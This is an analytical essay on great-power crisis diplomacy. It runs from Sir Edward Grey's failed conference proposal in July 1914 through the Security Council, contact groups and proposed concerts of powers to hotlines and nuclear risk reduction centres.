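The Balkan allies and the Ottomans made peace in London on 30 May 1913, but the allies were already quarrelling over the conquered land. At the end of June Bulgaria attacked Serbia and Greece, starting the Second Balkan War. The ambassadors were still meeting, but they did not prevent or settle the war. Bulgaria lost, and the Balkan states made their own peace in Bucharest in August. The great powers again stayed out of the fighting, so the war stayed contained. According to Annika Mombauer's *July Crisis 1914* (1914-1918-online), the two wars nearly doubled Serbia's territory and raised its population from 3 million to 4.5 million.

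The ambassadors agreed at the end of July to make Albania a sovereign principality and adjourned in August. Its borders left at least 30 per cent of Albanians outside the new state, and the ambassadors had no means of their own to protect those borders. Serbian troops stayed in some districts that the conference had given to Albania. In September the Serbian government warned that it might have to send a further expedition into Albania, and tension rose again when Albanian fighters seized the town of Dibra from Serbia. Italy proposed a collective warning to Serbia, but a similar one in August had achieved nothing, and the other powers showed little interest.

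Austria acted alone. On 18 October it gave Serbia eight days to leave Albania, and within three days Serbia had agreed. Grey did not object to the result, since Austria was enforcing what the conference had decided, but he was angry about the method, which he thought was "tantamount to breaking up the concert without any warning". To Austria, the affair suggested that an ultimatum worked better than more talks. Many of the powers also concluded that Russia would not fight for Serbia, and a British diplomat in St Petersburg reported as much at the end of October.

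### Four quiet weeks in the summer of 1914

On 28 June 1914 Gavrilo Princip, a young Bosnian Serb, shot dead Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the Austrian throne, in Sarajevo. The head of Serbian military intelligence was behind the plot, though the Serbian government had not approved it. Austria blamed Serbia at once but could not prove the connection.

Grey saw that the murder might lead to a general war. On 6 July Lichnowsky warned him that Austria intended to humiliate Serbia, and Grey answered that he would use all his influence to calm matters if trouble came. On the 8th he encouraged Russia to reassure Germany, and on the 9th he told Lichnowsky that he would continue the policy he had followed through the Balkan crisis. Shortly before the murder, the two men had agreed that the powers should resume their consultations if a new Balkan crisis arose. But Grey did not propose a meeting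 yet, because he meant to wait until the danger was plain enough to justify one.

Austria and Germany used the same weeks to prepare for war with Serbia. According to 1914-1918-online, an Austrian envoy went to Berlin on 5 July, and Germany promised to support Austria even if war with Serbia became a European war. Historians call this promise the "blank cheque". On 7 July Austria's ministers agreed, with only the Hungarian prime minister dissenting, that a purely diplomatic success would be worthless and that they should make demands that Serbia would almost certainly refuse. They hid the plan and sent senior figures on holiday to avoid suspicion. They also delayed delivering the demands until the French president had sailed from Russia after a state visit, so that French and Russian leaders could not discuss them in person.

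Some warnings still reached London. On 16 July the British ambassador in Vienna reported that Austria would use force unless Serbia complied immediately and unconditionally. On the 18th Sazonov warned that an Austrian ultimatum might lead Russia to take precautionary military measures. Lichnowsky nevertheless reported on the 20th that Grey was optimistic. Grey suggested direct talks between Austria and Russia, but the Russian ambassador was reluctant when the two men discussed the idea on the 22nd.

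### The ultimatum and Grey's proposals

The crisis then moved very quickly.

- **23 July.** At six in the evening Austria handed Serbia an ultimatum that allowed 48 hours for a reply. Among other things, it demanded that Austrian officials help to suppress subversive movements inside Serbia.
- **24 July.** Grey received the text and took the matter to the Cabinet, whose attention had been on Ireland. As The National Archives' *Sir Edward Grey’s doomed quest* recounts, he pressed Austria to extend the deadline. He also proposed that Britain, France, Germany and Italy, the four powers with no direct part in the quarrel, should mediate if trouble grew between Austria and Russia.
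- **25 July.** Grey put the idea to the German and Russian ambassadors. Serbia accepted nearly all the demands, but Austria broke off relations when the deadline expired. Russia decided on the preparatory measures that came before mobilisation, which began early the next day.
- **26 July.** The Foreign Office turned the plan into a formal proposal for a conference in London, at which the French, German and Italian ambassadors would meet Grey. Austria, Russia and Serbia were to suspend "active military operations" in the meantime.
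- **27 July.** Germany turned the conference down. Its foreign secretary told the British ambassador that it would amount to a court of arbitration, which could not meet unless Austria and Russia asked for it.
- **28 July.** Austria declared war on Serbia.
- **30 July.** The tsar ordered general mobilisation. He had cancelled a similar order the evening before, after a message from the German emperor, Wilhelm II.
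- **1 August.** Germany declared war on Russia.

Germany's refusal was the main obstacle, because only Germany had much influence over Austria. Lichnowsky favoured Grey's plan, but according to the National Archives, the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, never seriously considered it and Wilhelm rejected it. The other obstacles were that Russia at first preferred to talk to Austria directly, France hesitated, and rival proposals crossed by telegraph.

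Grey's new plan also differed from the 1912 conference in who would attend. Austria and Russia had both taken part in 1912 and could defend their own interests, but Grey now proposed that four other powers meet to discuss their quarrel. Two of the four belonged to the Entente, and Italy, though formally Austria's ally, opposed its action against Serbia, so Austria could reasonably expect to be outnumbered. Its leaders already had bad memories of the London conference, and on 31 July the Austrian prime minister called that experience "odious".

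### Whether the refusal decided for war

In 1915 Grey told a friend that the refusal of a conference had "decided the fate of peace or war for Europe". He thought a meeting could have settled the outstanding points honourably within a fortnight.

The Serbian reply gives this view some support. Serbia had conceded so much that only a few demands remained in dispute, and ambassadors could have drafted a compromise on them. After reading the reply, even Wilhelm thought every reason for war had gone. On 28 July he proposed that Austria occupy Belgrade, the Serbian capital, and stop there until Serbia had kept its promises. Grey independently suggested something similar the next day, so the British and German governments were closer than either realised.

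But the remaining demands were only part of the quarrel. Austria's ministers wanted a war with Serbia and had written the ultimatum to get one. A conference could have kept the peace only if Germany had forced Austria to accept the result, and Grey assumed in his account that Germany would have done so. He also credited the conference itself with the success of 1912, but Russia had backed down over the port before it met. In July 1914 neither Austria nor Russia had backed down, and both were preparing to fight.

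### McKinney's case against Grey

McKinney thinks Grey relied on a false analogy. Grey remembered that a conference had met in 1912 and peace had followed, and he concluded that the conference had caused the peace. McKinney thinks this mistake harmed British policy in two ways.

The success of the London conference gave Grey a reason to wait. He believed he had a remedy he could use when the crisis reached its height, so between 28 June and 22 July he did almost nothing beyond urging restraint. He did not inform the Cabinet of the danger until 24 July, and he left London for the country for the weekend of 25-26 July. Lord Crewe, a minister at the time, later said that the government had probably been "a little over-flattered" by the success of the Balkan conference.

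McKinney also argues that Grey's proposals tacitly encouraged Russia to mobilise. Germany's war plan required it to defeat France before Russia could bring its full army into the field, so every day of Russian preparation made the plan harder to carry out. Grey asked the parties to suspend military operations but not to stop mobilising. On 25 July he told the Russian ambassador that if Germany joined the mediation and the mediation failed, Germany would have thrown away its advantage in time. When Lichnowsky warned on the 26th that Germany would have to answer a Russian mobilisation, Nicolson replied that the main thing was to prevent active operations. Grey's plan was therefore useful to Russia whether or not the conference succeeded. It also undercut the British ambassador in St Petersburg, who was warning Sazonov that mobilisation would lead Germany to declare war.

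According to McKinney, information that Grey already had should have made him doubt the analogy with 1912. Kokovtsov, who had restrained Russia in 1912, had lost his post early in 1914. British diplomats were reporting that Russia was stronger and meant to be firmer, and that Austria was increasingly desperate. The powers had also had Ottoman land to divide in 1912, so each side could gain something, but in 1914 either Austria would humble Serbia or Russia would save it.

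McKinney suggests that Grey should have proposed an early investigation of the murder and promised Austria satisfaction if the evidence supported its charges. Once the ultimatum had arrived, he should have pressed Russia to delay mobilisation, perhaps through a personal appeal from King George V to the tsar. On 31 July Grey did propose that the four powers ensure that Austria obtained full satisfaction, provided that Serbia kept its sovereignty and territory. This time he also asked everyone to suspend military preparations, but Russia had already mobilised. McKinney calls British policy a contributing cause of the war and leaves open whether the war would have happened without it.

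The charge of inaction is stronger than the charge about mobilisation. Grey had three weeks of increasingly clear reports and would have risked little by proposing an inquiry. Austria might have refused, but its refusal would have revealed its intentions while there was still time to respond. Grey's indulgence towards Russia is well documented, but its effect is harder to show. Russian ministers were already seeking permission to mobilise on 24 July, and the preparatory measures started before Grey sent his full conference proposal. His words may have made Sazonov bolder later, but they cannot explain why Russia began preparing.

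A less flattering explanation is that Grey was never as confident as he appeared and talked of a conference because he did not want to risk Russia's friendship. The historian Christopher Clark's account of Grey suggests this. McKinney considers the explanation but objects that on 31 July Grey told Germany he would abandon Russia and France if they rejected a reasonable offer. The objection has some weight, although Grey would not have risked much by making such an offer so late.

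### The view that Britain had little influence

Several historians think that Grey could have done little. Mombauer elsewhere calls him peripheral to how the crisis developed. In 1914-1918-online she explains that the other powers were not decisive before 23 July because Austria and Germany had deceived them. She thinks it unfair to treat Grey's ambivalence as a cause of the war. Thomas Otte credits him with real leadership but finds that he could not sway the governments in Paris, Berlin and St Petersburg. Keith Neilson argues that Britain knew what Russia was doing but could not persuade it to stop.

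Austrian secrecy only partly explains Grey's conduct. He did not know the terms of the ultimatum or how much support Germany had promised, but he had reports that Austria was likely to use force and Russia to respond. The argument about influence is harder to answer. If Austria had already chosen war and Germany had agreed to support it, a British proposal in early July might only have led them to hide their plans better.

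Other critics wanted Grey to threaten Germany. On 25 July Sir Eyre Crowe, a senior Foreign Office official, urged him to put the whole fleet on a war footing as soon as Austria or Russia began to mobilise, so that Germany would see the danger of fighting Britain. In a comment reproduced by the National Archives, Grey judged it too early to state his position to France and Russia. Mombauer points out that he could not have promised to fight, because the Cabinet was divided until Germany invaded Belgium. Grey also feared that a promise would make France and Russia more willing to risk war. This defends him well against Crowe's criticism but not against McKinney's, because he could have proposed an inquiry or asked Russia to wait without a promise of war from the Cabinet.

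How much blame Grey deserves depends on what one thinks caused the war. If Germany set out to dominate Europe, as Fritz Fischer and others believe, British diplomacy was largely irrelevant. Luigi Albertini thought the war was avoidable and that the powers would probably have agreed on a halt in Belgrade if Russia had mobilised later. On his view, losing even a few days mattered a great deal.

### The clocks of 1912 and 1914

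Grey wrote in his memoirs that the second conference could have been "set to work at a day's notice". He was probably right about the practical arrangements, since the five ambassadors of 1912 were all still in London and knew one another and the procedure. The long delay in 1912 had come from getting governments to agree. Russia had to give up the port, and then the powers had to choose the members and the place.

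| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| Grey's agreement to informal talks until the first meeting, 1912 | 26 days |
| Sittings of the conference, 1912-13 | About 8 months |
| Time that Austria gave Serbia in October 1913 | 8 days |
| The murder in Sarajevo until the ultimatum, 1914 | 25 days |
| Time that Austria gave Serbia in July 1914 | 48 hours |
| Grey's conference proposal until Austria declared war on Serbia | 2 days |
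| Grey's conference proposal until Russia's general mobilisation | 4 days |
| Grey's estimate of the time a conference would need | A fortnight |

The quiet weeks after the murder lasted almost exactly as long as it had taken to convene the first conference. If Grey had proposed a meeting at the end of June, and the governments had taken just as long to agree, the ambassadors would have gathered around when the ultimatum reached Belgrade. They would have had little to discuss at first, since Austria had not yet made any demands, but they could have been in session when the demands came.

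Grey's estimate of a fortnight also looks optimistic given the earlier record, since the powers took months over Scutari alone. In April 1913 the French foreign minister complained that the powers needed a fortnight to agree on a message to the Balkan allies, who took another fortnight to send an unsatisfactory answer. The powers could tolerate such delays in 1913 because their own armies were not yet racing to mobilise against each other.

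Armies and navies moved much faster than a conference could in 1914. Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the navy, told Grey on 25 July that the British fleet could mobilise in 24 hours. Germany's generals believed that each day they waited reduced their chance of winning. A conference that took a fortnight would therefore have needed a halt to mobilisation on its first day, but Grey did not ask for a halt until 31 July.

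## Who sits in a great-power forum, from 1945 to today

In July 1914 nobody could make Germany attend a conference, and Grey's plan left out Austria and Russia, the two powers he most needed to restrain. The founders of the United Nations dealt with both problems in 1945 by naming the great powers in a treaty and giving them permanent seats. Membership is the most important choice in designing such a forum, because every government added gets the chance to block decisions, while the members may later need help from one they left out.

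### The Security Council

The UN Charter gives permanent seats on the Security Council to China, France, Russia (until 1991 the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom and the United States. The General Assembly, where every UN member has one vote, elects ten other states for two-year terms. The Council can impose sanctions or authorise war, and all UN members have promised in the Charter to carry out its decisions.

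The Council is easy to convene. A different member takes the presidency each month, and the president must call a meeting if any member asks for one. The agenda normally goes out three days ahead, but in an emergency it can go out with the notice of the meeting. Since every delegation is already in New York, the members can gather within hours. On 2 August 1990, the day Iraq invaded Kuwait, the Council met and demanded that Iraq withdraw.

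A Security Council resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes. Except on questions of procedure, any permanent member can veto a resolution by voting against it. By custom, a permanent member that abstains or stays away does not block the decision. The Soviet Union was boycotting the Council when North Korea invaded South Korea in June 1950, so the other members could call on states to help defend the South.

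The Charter contains a weak safeguard against governments judging their own case. A party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on recommending a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on sanctions or military action, so a permanent member can always veto such measures against itself.

The Security Council was already in emergency session, with Russia in the chair, when President Vladimir Putin announced the invasion of Ukraine on the evening of 23 February 2022. Two days later eleven members voted for a resolution demanding that Russia withdraw, three abstained, and Russia vetoed it. The Council could still refer the matter to the General Assembly, because a referral is a procedural decision and can't be vetoed. The Assembly condemned the invasion on 2 March by 141 votes to 5, but it could only recommend a withdrawal. The columnist K. C. Singh writes in *Optics Over Substance*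 that the United States has likewise used its veto to stop the Council from acting on its war with Iran.

The founders knowingly accepted this weakness. When smaller states attacked the veto at the San Francisco conference in 1945, the American delegate Tom Connally tore up a copy of the draft Charter to show that without the veto there would be no Charter. No great power was likely to join a body that could order a war against it, and such a war would have been a world war anyway. The veto kept the powers in the organisation. Engelsberg Ideas' *How to renew world order* faults the founders instead for unrealistically assuming that the Western allies and the Soviet Union would go on cooperating.

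The Concert of Europe had no veto. The political scientist Harald Müller (2019) writes in *The Concert of Europe* that a power that disagreed but had no overwhelming interest at stake could stand aside and let the others proceed. A permanent member of the UN Security Council can do much the same by abstaining, as China did in November 1990 when the Council authorised force against Iraq. The two systems differ when a power cares enough to resist. In 1840 four members of the Concert went ahead against France's wishes, whereas on the Council a permanent member can veto such a decision.

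### The Contact Group on Bosnia

When the Council is deadlocked or too large for detailed bargaining, governments often turn to a contact group. The best-known example dealt with Bosnia, where Bosniaks, Croats and Serbs had been at war since 1992. UN and European Union mediators had already proposed several peace plans, but all failed, partly because the large powers did not push for them together.

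In April 1994 the United States, Russia, Britain, France and Germany formed their own group to deal with the war in Bosnia, without giving Bosnia a seat. The group had no treaty, headquarters or voting rule. Senior officials met frequently, and the foreign ministers joined them when something needed approval. Each member had some influence over the war. Britain and France had peacekeepers on the ground, Russia had ties to the Serbs, and the United States had air power and the Bosnian government's trust.

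In July the group presented a map that gave 51 per cent of the country to a federation of Bosniaks and Croats and 49 per cent to the Serbs, who then held about 70 per cent. The parties could not negotiate changes. The Bosnian government accepted the map and the Bosnian Serbs refused. Slobodan Milošević, the president of Serbia, who wanted relief from sanctions, closed his border to the Bosnian Serbs in August, but they still refused.

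The five governments could not agree on what to do next. In November the United States stopped helping to enforce the arms embargo on the Bosnian government, although its European partners feared for their peacekeepers. The war continued, and in July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces murdered about 8,000 Bosniak men and boys at Srebrenica.

The war ended that autumn, after NATO had bombed the Bosnian Serbs and after Croatian and Bosnian troops had cut Serb-held territory to about half the country. The American envoy Richard Holbrooke had by then taken over most of the negotiating. The presidents of Bosnia, Croatia and Serbia met at an air base in Dayton, Ohio, with the group's envoys present, and on 21 November agreed on a settlement that kept the 51 to 49 division.

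The Contact Group therefore supplied the main terms of the peace, but it took force and one dominant mediator, more than a year later, to make the parties accept them and end the war. The group also kept Russia involved in the diplomacy while NATO bombed the side Russia favoured, which probably lowered the risk of a wider quarrel.

The group's small size also caused friction because Italy was left out, even though it lies across the Adriatic from the former Yugoslavia and NATO flew many of its missions from Italian bases. In September 1995 Italy protested by refusing to let the United States station stealth aircraft there. Italy later joined the group.

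### The six powers and Iran

Britain, France and Germany began talks with Iran in 2003, after the discovery of undeclared nuclear sites there. China, Russia and the United States joined them in 2006. Diplomats called the group the P5+1, meaning the five permanent members of the Security Council plus Germany. The EU's foreign policy chief coordinated the six and spoke for them, so Iran did not have to negotiate with each one separately.

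The six powers negotiating with Iran included every veto holder on the UN Security Council, so whatever they agreed could pass the Council. The Council imposed four rounds of sanctions on Iran between 2006 and 2010. The talks made little progress until American and Iranian officials met secretly in Oman. The six powers and Iran reached an interim agreement in November 2013 and a full one in Vienna on 14 July 2015.

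Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, far below the roughly 90 per cent that weapons usually need. It would keep no more than 300 kilograms of this material and cut its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from about 19,000 to about 6,000. Inspectors would check that Iran kept to these limits. In return, the powers would lift most of their nuclear-related sanctions.

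The negotiators also found a way round the veto. If a participant complained that Iran was seriously breaking the agreement, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. Any permanent member could veto that vote, but doing so would bring the sanctions back, so Russia could not use its veto to protect Iran.

This protected the agreement against Iranian cheating but not against an American withdrawal. Inspectors repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to the limits, but President Donald Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. Iran began to exceed the limits the next year and was enriching to 60 per cent by 2021. Israel and then the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. Britain, France and Germany started the 30-day procedure in August, and the UN sanctions returned at the end of September,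 although Russia and China denied that this was lawful. By 2026 the United States was at war with Iran.

The six powers were the right members for getting an agreement through the Council. Israel and the Arab states of the Gulf, which felt most threatened by Iran, were not part of the talks, and Israel campaigned against the agreement from the start. If they had taken part, there might have been no agreement.

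### Haass and Kupchan's global concert

A contact group disperses when its crisis is over. In a March 2021 article in *Foreign Affairs*, Richard Haass, then president of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, and Charles Kupchan, a professor at Georgetown University, proposed a permanent group. The Council published a shorter version of their proposal, *A Concert of Powers for a Global Era*.

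The members would be China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia and the United States, which together account for about 70 per cent of the world's economic output and military spending. Membership would depend on power and influence, whatever the form of government. Each member would send a senior permanent representative to a headquarters with its own secretariat. The New Statesman (2021) reports that the headquarters might be in Geneva or Singapore. Leaders would meet regularly and whenever a crisis required it.

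The African Union, the Arab League, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) and the Organization of American States would keep delegations at the headquarters without being members. The six members would invite these organisations, and any countries concerned, to discussions that affected their regions.

The concert would hold no votes and make no binding decisions. Its members would try to persuade each other and then leave the UN and other bodies to decide and act. Stewart Patrick explains in World Politics Review's *A Concert of Powers Is an Idea Whose Time Has Come—and Gone* that one of its main purposes would be to deal with regional security crises at short notice. Members would promise to respect existing borders but could still act alone when they thought their vital interests were at stake. Haass and Kupchan hope that constant discussion would make members act alone less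 often.

This is a standing forum in the full sense, and it would be well placed to warn its members of trouble and help them agree on what to do. But it could do little once a member had decided to act alone. Haass and Kupchan suggest that a concert formed after the Cold War might have prevented Russia from seizing land in Georgia and Ukraine, which is hard to believe because Russia would presumably have claimed a vital interest in both cases. They are more persuasive in arguing that a great-power group could have helped contain the coronavirus pandemic by coordinating a response from the first day, since no member stood to gain from its spread.

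### Müller's larger version

Müller had published his own proposal in 2019. He agrees that a modern concert should be informal and should prepare decisions for the UN without replacing it, but he wants more members so that every region and culture has a place, though he accepts that this would make the group less efficient. He thinks the closest existing body is the G20, a forum of large economies that deals mostly with economic questions, and suggests that it could take on more security issues.

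He also wants to correct some faults of the old Concert. It published its records very late, which made outsiders distrust it, and it did nothing to limit the arms race before 1914. His concert would consult countries that fall just short of membership and let the General Assembly debate its positions in public. Leaders would still have time for private talks, and he expects balancing privacy and openness to always be difficult.

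### Objections and replies

A sphere of influence is a region where one great power claims the final say over weaker states' affairs. The historian Robert Skidelsky, writing for Project Syndicate, notes that such spheres were integral to the old Concert powers' calculations. A new concert could revive them if each member kept quiet about what the others did to their neighbours.

Haass and Kupchan answered this and other criticisms in an exchange that the magazine Majalla reprinted from *Foreign Affairs*. They argue that spheres of influence are more likely to return without a concert. Their commitment to existing borders also counts against such spheres, but the exception for vital interests weakens that commitment, since a great power that wants to control a neighbour usually says that its security requires it to.

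Nicu Popescu, of the European Council on Foreign Relations, makes a related criticism in the same exchange. He doubts that China would have joined in sanctions against Russia over Ukraine in 2014, and thinks either the concert or the Western alliances would soon collapse. Haass and Kupchan call this a false choice, because the alliances would remain and the United States and its democratic partners would hold four of the six seats. But a majority gives them little advantage in a body that doesn't vote, and it might persuade China and Russia that they were outnumbered, as Austria had reason to expect it would be in 1914.

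Critics also object that a concert would settle the affairs of countries that have no seat. Haass and Kupchan reply that this is intentional, because such groups work by including "only the states that need to be there". Alan Alexandroff and Colin Bradford, specialists on summit diplomacy, think six members are too few even for the great powers' purposes. They argue that India and Japan would be left to mediate between China, Russia, the United States and Europe, while in the G20 different groups of states could help on different questions. Haass and Kupchan answer that twenty members are harder to manage than six and that the G20 has generally avoided security issues.

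Supporters of small groups cite the Iran talks, the six-party talks on North Korea's nuclear weapons, and the "Normandy" group of France, Germany, Russia and Ukraine. These are weak examples. North Korea left its talks in 2009 and kept testing weapons, and the Normandy group ended when Russia invaded Ukraine. A larger group might have done no better, but the record does not show that a small one can make an agreement last.

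The most serious objection is that rival powers have too few aims in common. Popescu argues that the old Concert worked only because its members might go to war against one of their own. Nuclear weapons make that threat less believable, so the members of a modern concert would feel less urgency to compromise. But nuclear powers also have more to fear from an accidental war, which could make compromise more urgent. Müller worries more about the leaders. He thought Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping were unlikely founders of a body that depends on self-restraint, and feared that only a catastrophe, which a concert is meant to prevent, would change such leaders' minds.

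Popescu points out that the first peace among the Concert's members lasted only 38 years. Haass and Kupchan reply that they would gladly accept a similar peace until 2060. Popescu also describes the years after 1853 as nearly a century of wars among the members, but Müller counts 43 years without such a war, from 1871 to 1914.

One way to get shared aims is to choose members by their values. *How to renew world order* calls for a revived concert of democracies. Its members would trust each other more easily, but they would still have to negotiate with Russia and China elsewhere. A concert that includes rivals needs only a narrow common aim, such as not obstructing one another in a local war. The powers shared that aim over Kuwait in 1990 and, most of the time, over Bosnia.

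### New formats in 2025 and 2026

Kupchan has since expanded his proposal, though no government has adopted it. In the Georgetown SFS interview *The global order is breaking down, but what comes next?*, he calls the UN too big and too often paralysed by vetoes, and proposes a system of several concerts to oversee a world in which each region largely follows its own rules.

The "Core 5" is a rumoured proposal, reported by *Politico* in December 2025, for a new group of the United States, China, India, Japan and Russia. Its members would be those of Haass and Kupchan's concert without the European Union. *Trump administration discusses creating alternative to G7 with China and Russia*, a summary on the Ukrainian site Censor.NET, traces the idea to a longer, unpublished version of the US National Security Strategy. The White House denied that any such version existed. The headline also overstates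 the article's evidence. A former official from Trump's first term said there had been talk that the G7 and the Security Council were unsuited to their work, but that "nothing regarding C5 or C7 was officially discussed".

Trump, Xi and Putin met in the Chinese city of Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during a summit of Asian and Pacific economies. It was the first three-way meeting of their countries' leaders. The Star's *Once unthinkable, Trump-Xi-Putin summit makes Russia and Beijing the biggest winners* (2026) says they talked for 90 minutes, while Outlook India's *Three Anxious Powers on a Trampoline* puts it at about 80.

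They issued a declaration with four points, which Global Times' *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) prints in full:

- The three countries will work to reform the UN so that it can respond better to global challenges.
- They plan to produce and supply more refined petroleum.
- The International Criminal Court, which has issued a warrant for Putin's arrest, must not abuse its jurisdiction.
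- A nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and the three will hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks.

Trump called this a first-of-its-kind peace declaration at a press conference reported in Xinhua's *Trump calls trilateral summit with Xi, Putin one of most momentous in years* (2026). The three-way format was new, but Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had made the nuclear pledge in the same words in 1985. The leaders of all five permanent members repeated it in January 2022, the month before Russia invaded Ukraine. Their joint statement, on the US government's document site govinfo (2022), also promised "constructive dialogue".

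Before the summit, many people feared another Yalta, the February 1945 conference at which Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin settled Poland's eastern border without the Poles. Al-Monitor's *Xi, Trump and Putin begin unprecedented summit in China* (2026) reported fears that the three leaders would divide the world into spheres of influence, but they did not. Bonnie Glaser, in the German Marshall Fund's *The Trump-Xi-Putin Trilateral* (2026), points out that the declaration has no timetable or targets and does not mention the wars in Ukraine and Iran. She thinks the test will be whether the nuclear dialogue ever takes place.

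Even so, the choice of members caused offence. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *After Putin’s photo op, Europe must rejoin great-power diplomacy* warns that the summit began to make it normal for three powers to discuss peace without Europe or Ukraine, and calls for both to take part in any talks on European security. The commentary in Outlook India predicts that India will not accept "a trilateral directorate over its neighbourhood".

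The three also want different things. Hindustan Times' *What the Shenzhen trilateral signalled, and what it didn’t* (2026) describes a convergence of interests among leaders with different wider ambitions. The Russian China specialist Ivan Zuenko, in Kommersant's *«Саммит адекватных»* ("A summit of reasonable people"), thinks China was the least interested in meeting and agreed mainly because refusing might have brought Russia and the United States closer together. He expects China to keep preferring two-way talks and very broad forums. Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, asks in the Council's *Six Experts on the Significance of Trump, Xi, and Putin’s First Trilateral* (2026) whether the format will last. So far it consists of one meeting, with no procedure for calling another.

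### Size, speed and legitimacy

Haass and Kupchan believe that including more states almost always makes it harder to get things done. A quarrel between any two members can hold up the rest, and the number of pairs grows faster than the membership. Six members form 15 pairs, the Security Council's fifteen form 105, and a group of twenty forms 190.

Size has much less effect on how soon a forum can meet, since even the Council's fifteen members can assemble in hours. The five-member Contact Group took 19 months from its formation to reach the Dayton settlement, and the six powers took nine years to reach the full agreement with Iran. Ending a war is much harder than passing a resolution, so these times are not directly comparable. In both cases, the delay came from disagreement over terms, which meeting sooner would not have resolved.

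Legitimacy means that states outside the forum accept its decisions as rightful. This matters in practice because the forum often needs help from outsiders, such as opening their air bases or enforcing sanctions. Leaving a state out simplifies the talks but may cause the members trouble later, as it did for the United States when it needed Italy's bases.

The Bosnia and Iran groups gained legitimacy by taking their results to the Security Council, which is close to what both Müller and Haass and Kupchan recommend for a concert. The Council unanimously endorsed the Bosnian peace one day after the parties signed it in Paris in December 1995, and the Iran agreement six days after its conclusion, so it added very little delay once the powers had agreed. The Iran group included every veto holder, but the Bosnia group lacked China and had to rely on it not to object.

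This method fails when a permanent member rejects the result, because that member can veto the endorsement. It is also too slow if the powers have to act within hours, before they can negotiate a text and put it to a vote. In that case, outsiders would need to have accepted the powers' procedure before the emergency began.

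## Fast warning and joint action in nuclear, health, financial and cyber emergencies

The ambassadors who met Grey in 1912 could telegraph their governments, but nobody in any capital had the job of taking an urgent warning from a rival at night. The conference also could not act by itself, since the governments had to carry out every decision. After 1945 states set up arrangements for fast warning and for joint action. Warning systems connect offices staffed day and night, usually under rules about what to report and how soon. In joint action, technical authorities with their own legal powers, such as central banks, use those powers together without waiting for political leaders to meet. Governments created most of these arrangements after an emergency in which they had badly needed one.

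### The Moscow-Washington hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had his final acceptance read out on Moscow radio because diplomatic channels were too slow. The two governments agreed on a direct link the following June. Their *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) reserves it for emergencies and obliges each side to deliver a message promptly to its head of government. An American paper reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists gives the example of a military crisis that moves too fast for normal consultation.

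The hotline between Washington and Moscow began as teleprinters joined by a cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, according to the Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements*. Each side wrote in its own language and the other side translated. The negotiators preferred text to a telephone because a conversation would have depended on instant interpretation, while a leader could read a written message carefully before replying. Soldiers ran the American terminal, in the Pentagon's command centre, and civilians ran the Russian one. Operators tested the link every day. The governments added fax machines in the 1980s and have used a secure form of email since 2008.

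In June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, Washington and Moscow used the hotline almost two dozen times. After Israeli forces attacked the American spy ship *Liberty*, President Lyndon Johnson told Moscow that the American aircraft heading for the ship were only going to investigate. Two days later the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, used the hotline to threaten military action unless Israel halted its advance, and Johnson moved a fleet closer to Syria. The hotline thus prevented a misunderstanding over the aircraft, but it also carried a threat. Neither government has published a full list of its uses, so outsiders cannot judge how often it made a difference.

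### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

A message to a head of government is little help when two warships are about to collide. American and Soviet ships harassed each other throughout the 1960s, and in May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet ships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. The navies negotiated a remedy themselves, the Incidents at Sea Agreement. US Navy Secretary John Warner and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, the head of the Soviet navy, signed it in Moscow on 25 May 1972.

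Under the agreement, captains keep clear of the other navy's formations and use agreed signals to show what they are about to do. They may not simulate an attack by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships. Each government normally gives mariners three to five days' notice of any action that could endanger ships or aircraft on the high seas. Officers on the bridge apply the rules, naval attachés pass on complaints, and senior officers of the two navies meet annually to review what went wrong.

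The agreement needed no new staff because it gave instructions to crews already at sea. It also left the discussion of dangerous encounters to sailors, who had a professional interest in avoiding collisions and could talk about them without arguing about the Cold War. However, it applied only on the high seas. In February 1988 Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships in Black Sea waters claimed by the Soviet Union. Rules of seamanship could not settle the governments' disagreement about whether the American ships had any right to be there.

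### The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported the launch of five American missiles. The colonel on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided not to escalate the alert. That November Soviet commanders raised their forces' readiness because they suspected that a NATO exercise was cover for a real attack. By then Warner, now a senator, and his colleague Sam Nunn were already calling for a pair of centres to watch around the clock for events that might lead to a nuclear incident.

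Their working group wanted the centres to manage crises and discuss nuclear doctrine as well. The agreement that the two governments signed in September 1987 restricted the centres to exchanging the notifications that arms treaties required (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, 2023). CIA reports from the time show that the Soviet delegation had insisted on limiting the plan to nuclear matters, although some American commentators suspected President Reagan of shrinking it to keep Congress out of the negotiations.

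The American centre, which opened on 1 April 1988, belongs to the State Department, and the Russian one to the Defence Ministry. Diplomats, civil servants and technicians staff the American centre, according to the US State Department's *United States Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NRRC)* (2012). They work in three eight-hour shifts, and the agreement requires one officer on each shift to be qualified in Russian. They follow written procedures for processing each kind of message. The two centres exchange test messages every two hours, so each soon finds out if nobody is on duty at the other.

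Most of what the nuclear risk reduction centres send is routine. Under New START, the 2010 treaty that limited long-range nuclear weapons, the United States and Russia exchanged more than 25,000 notifications about events such as the movement of missiles and bombers. The American centre has also taken on messages about conventional forces, chemical weapons and cyber incidents, and now serves more than 50 foreign governments. Governments agree on the form of each notice in advance, so a watch officer can send it without asking a minister. Gottemoeller and Zhukov regard this as one of the system's main strengths.

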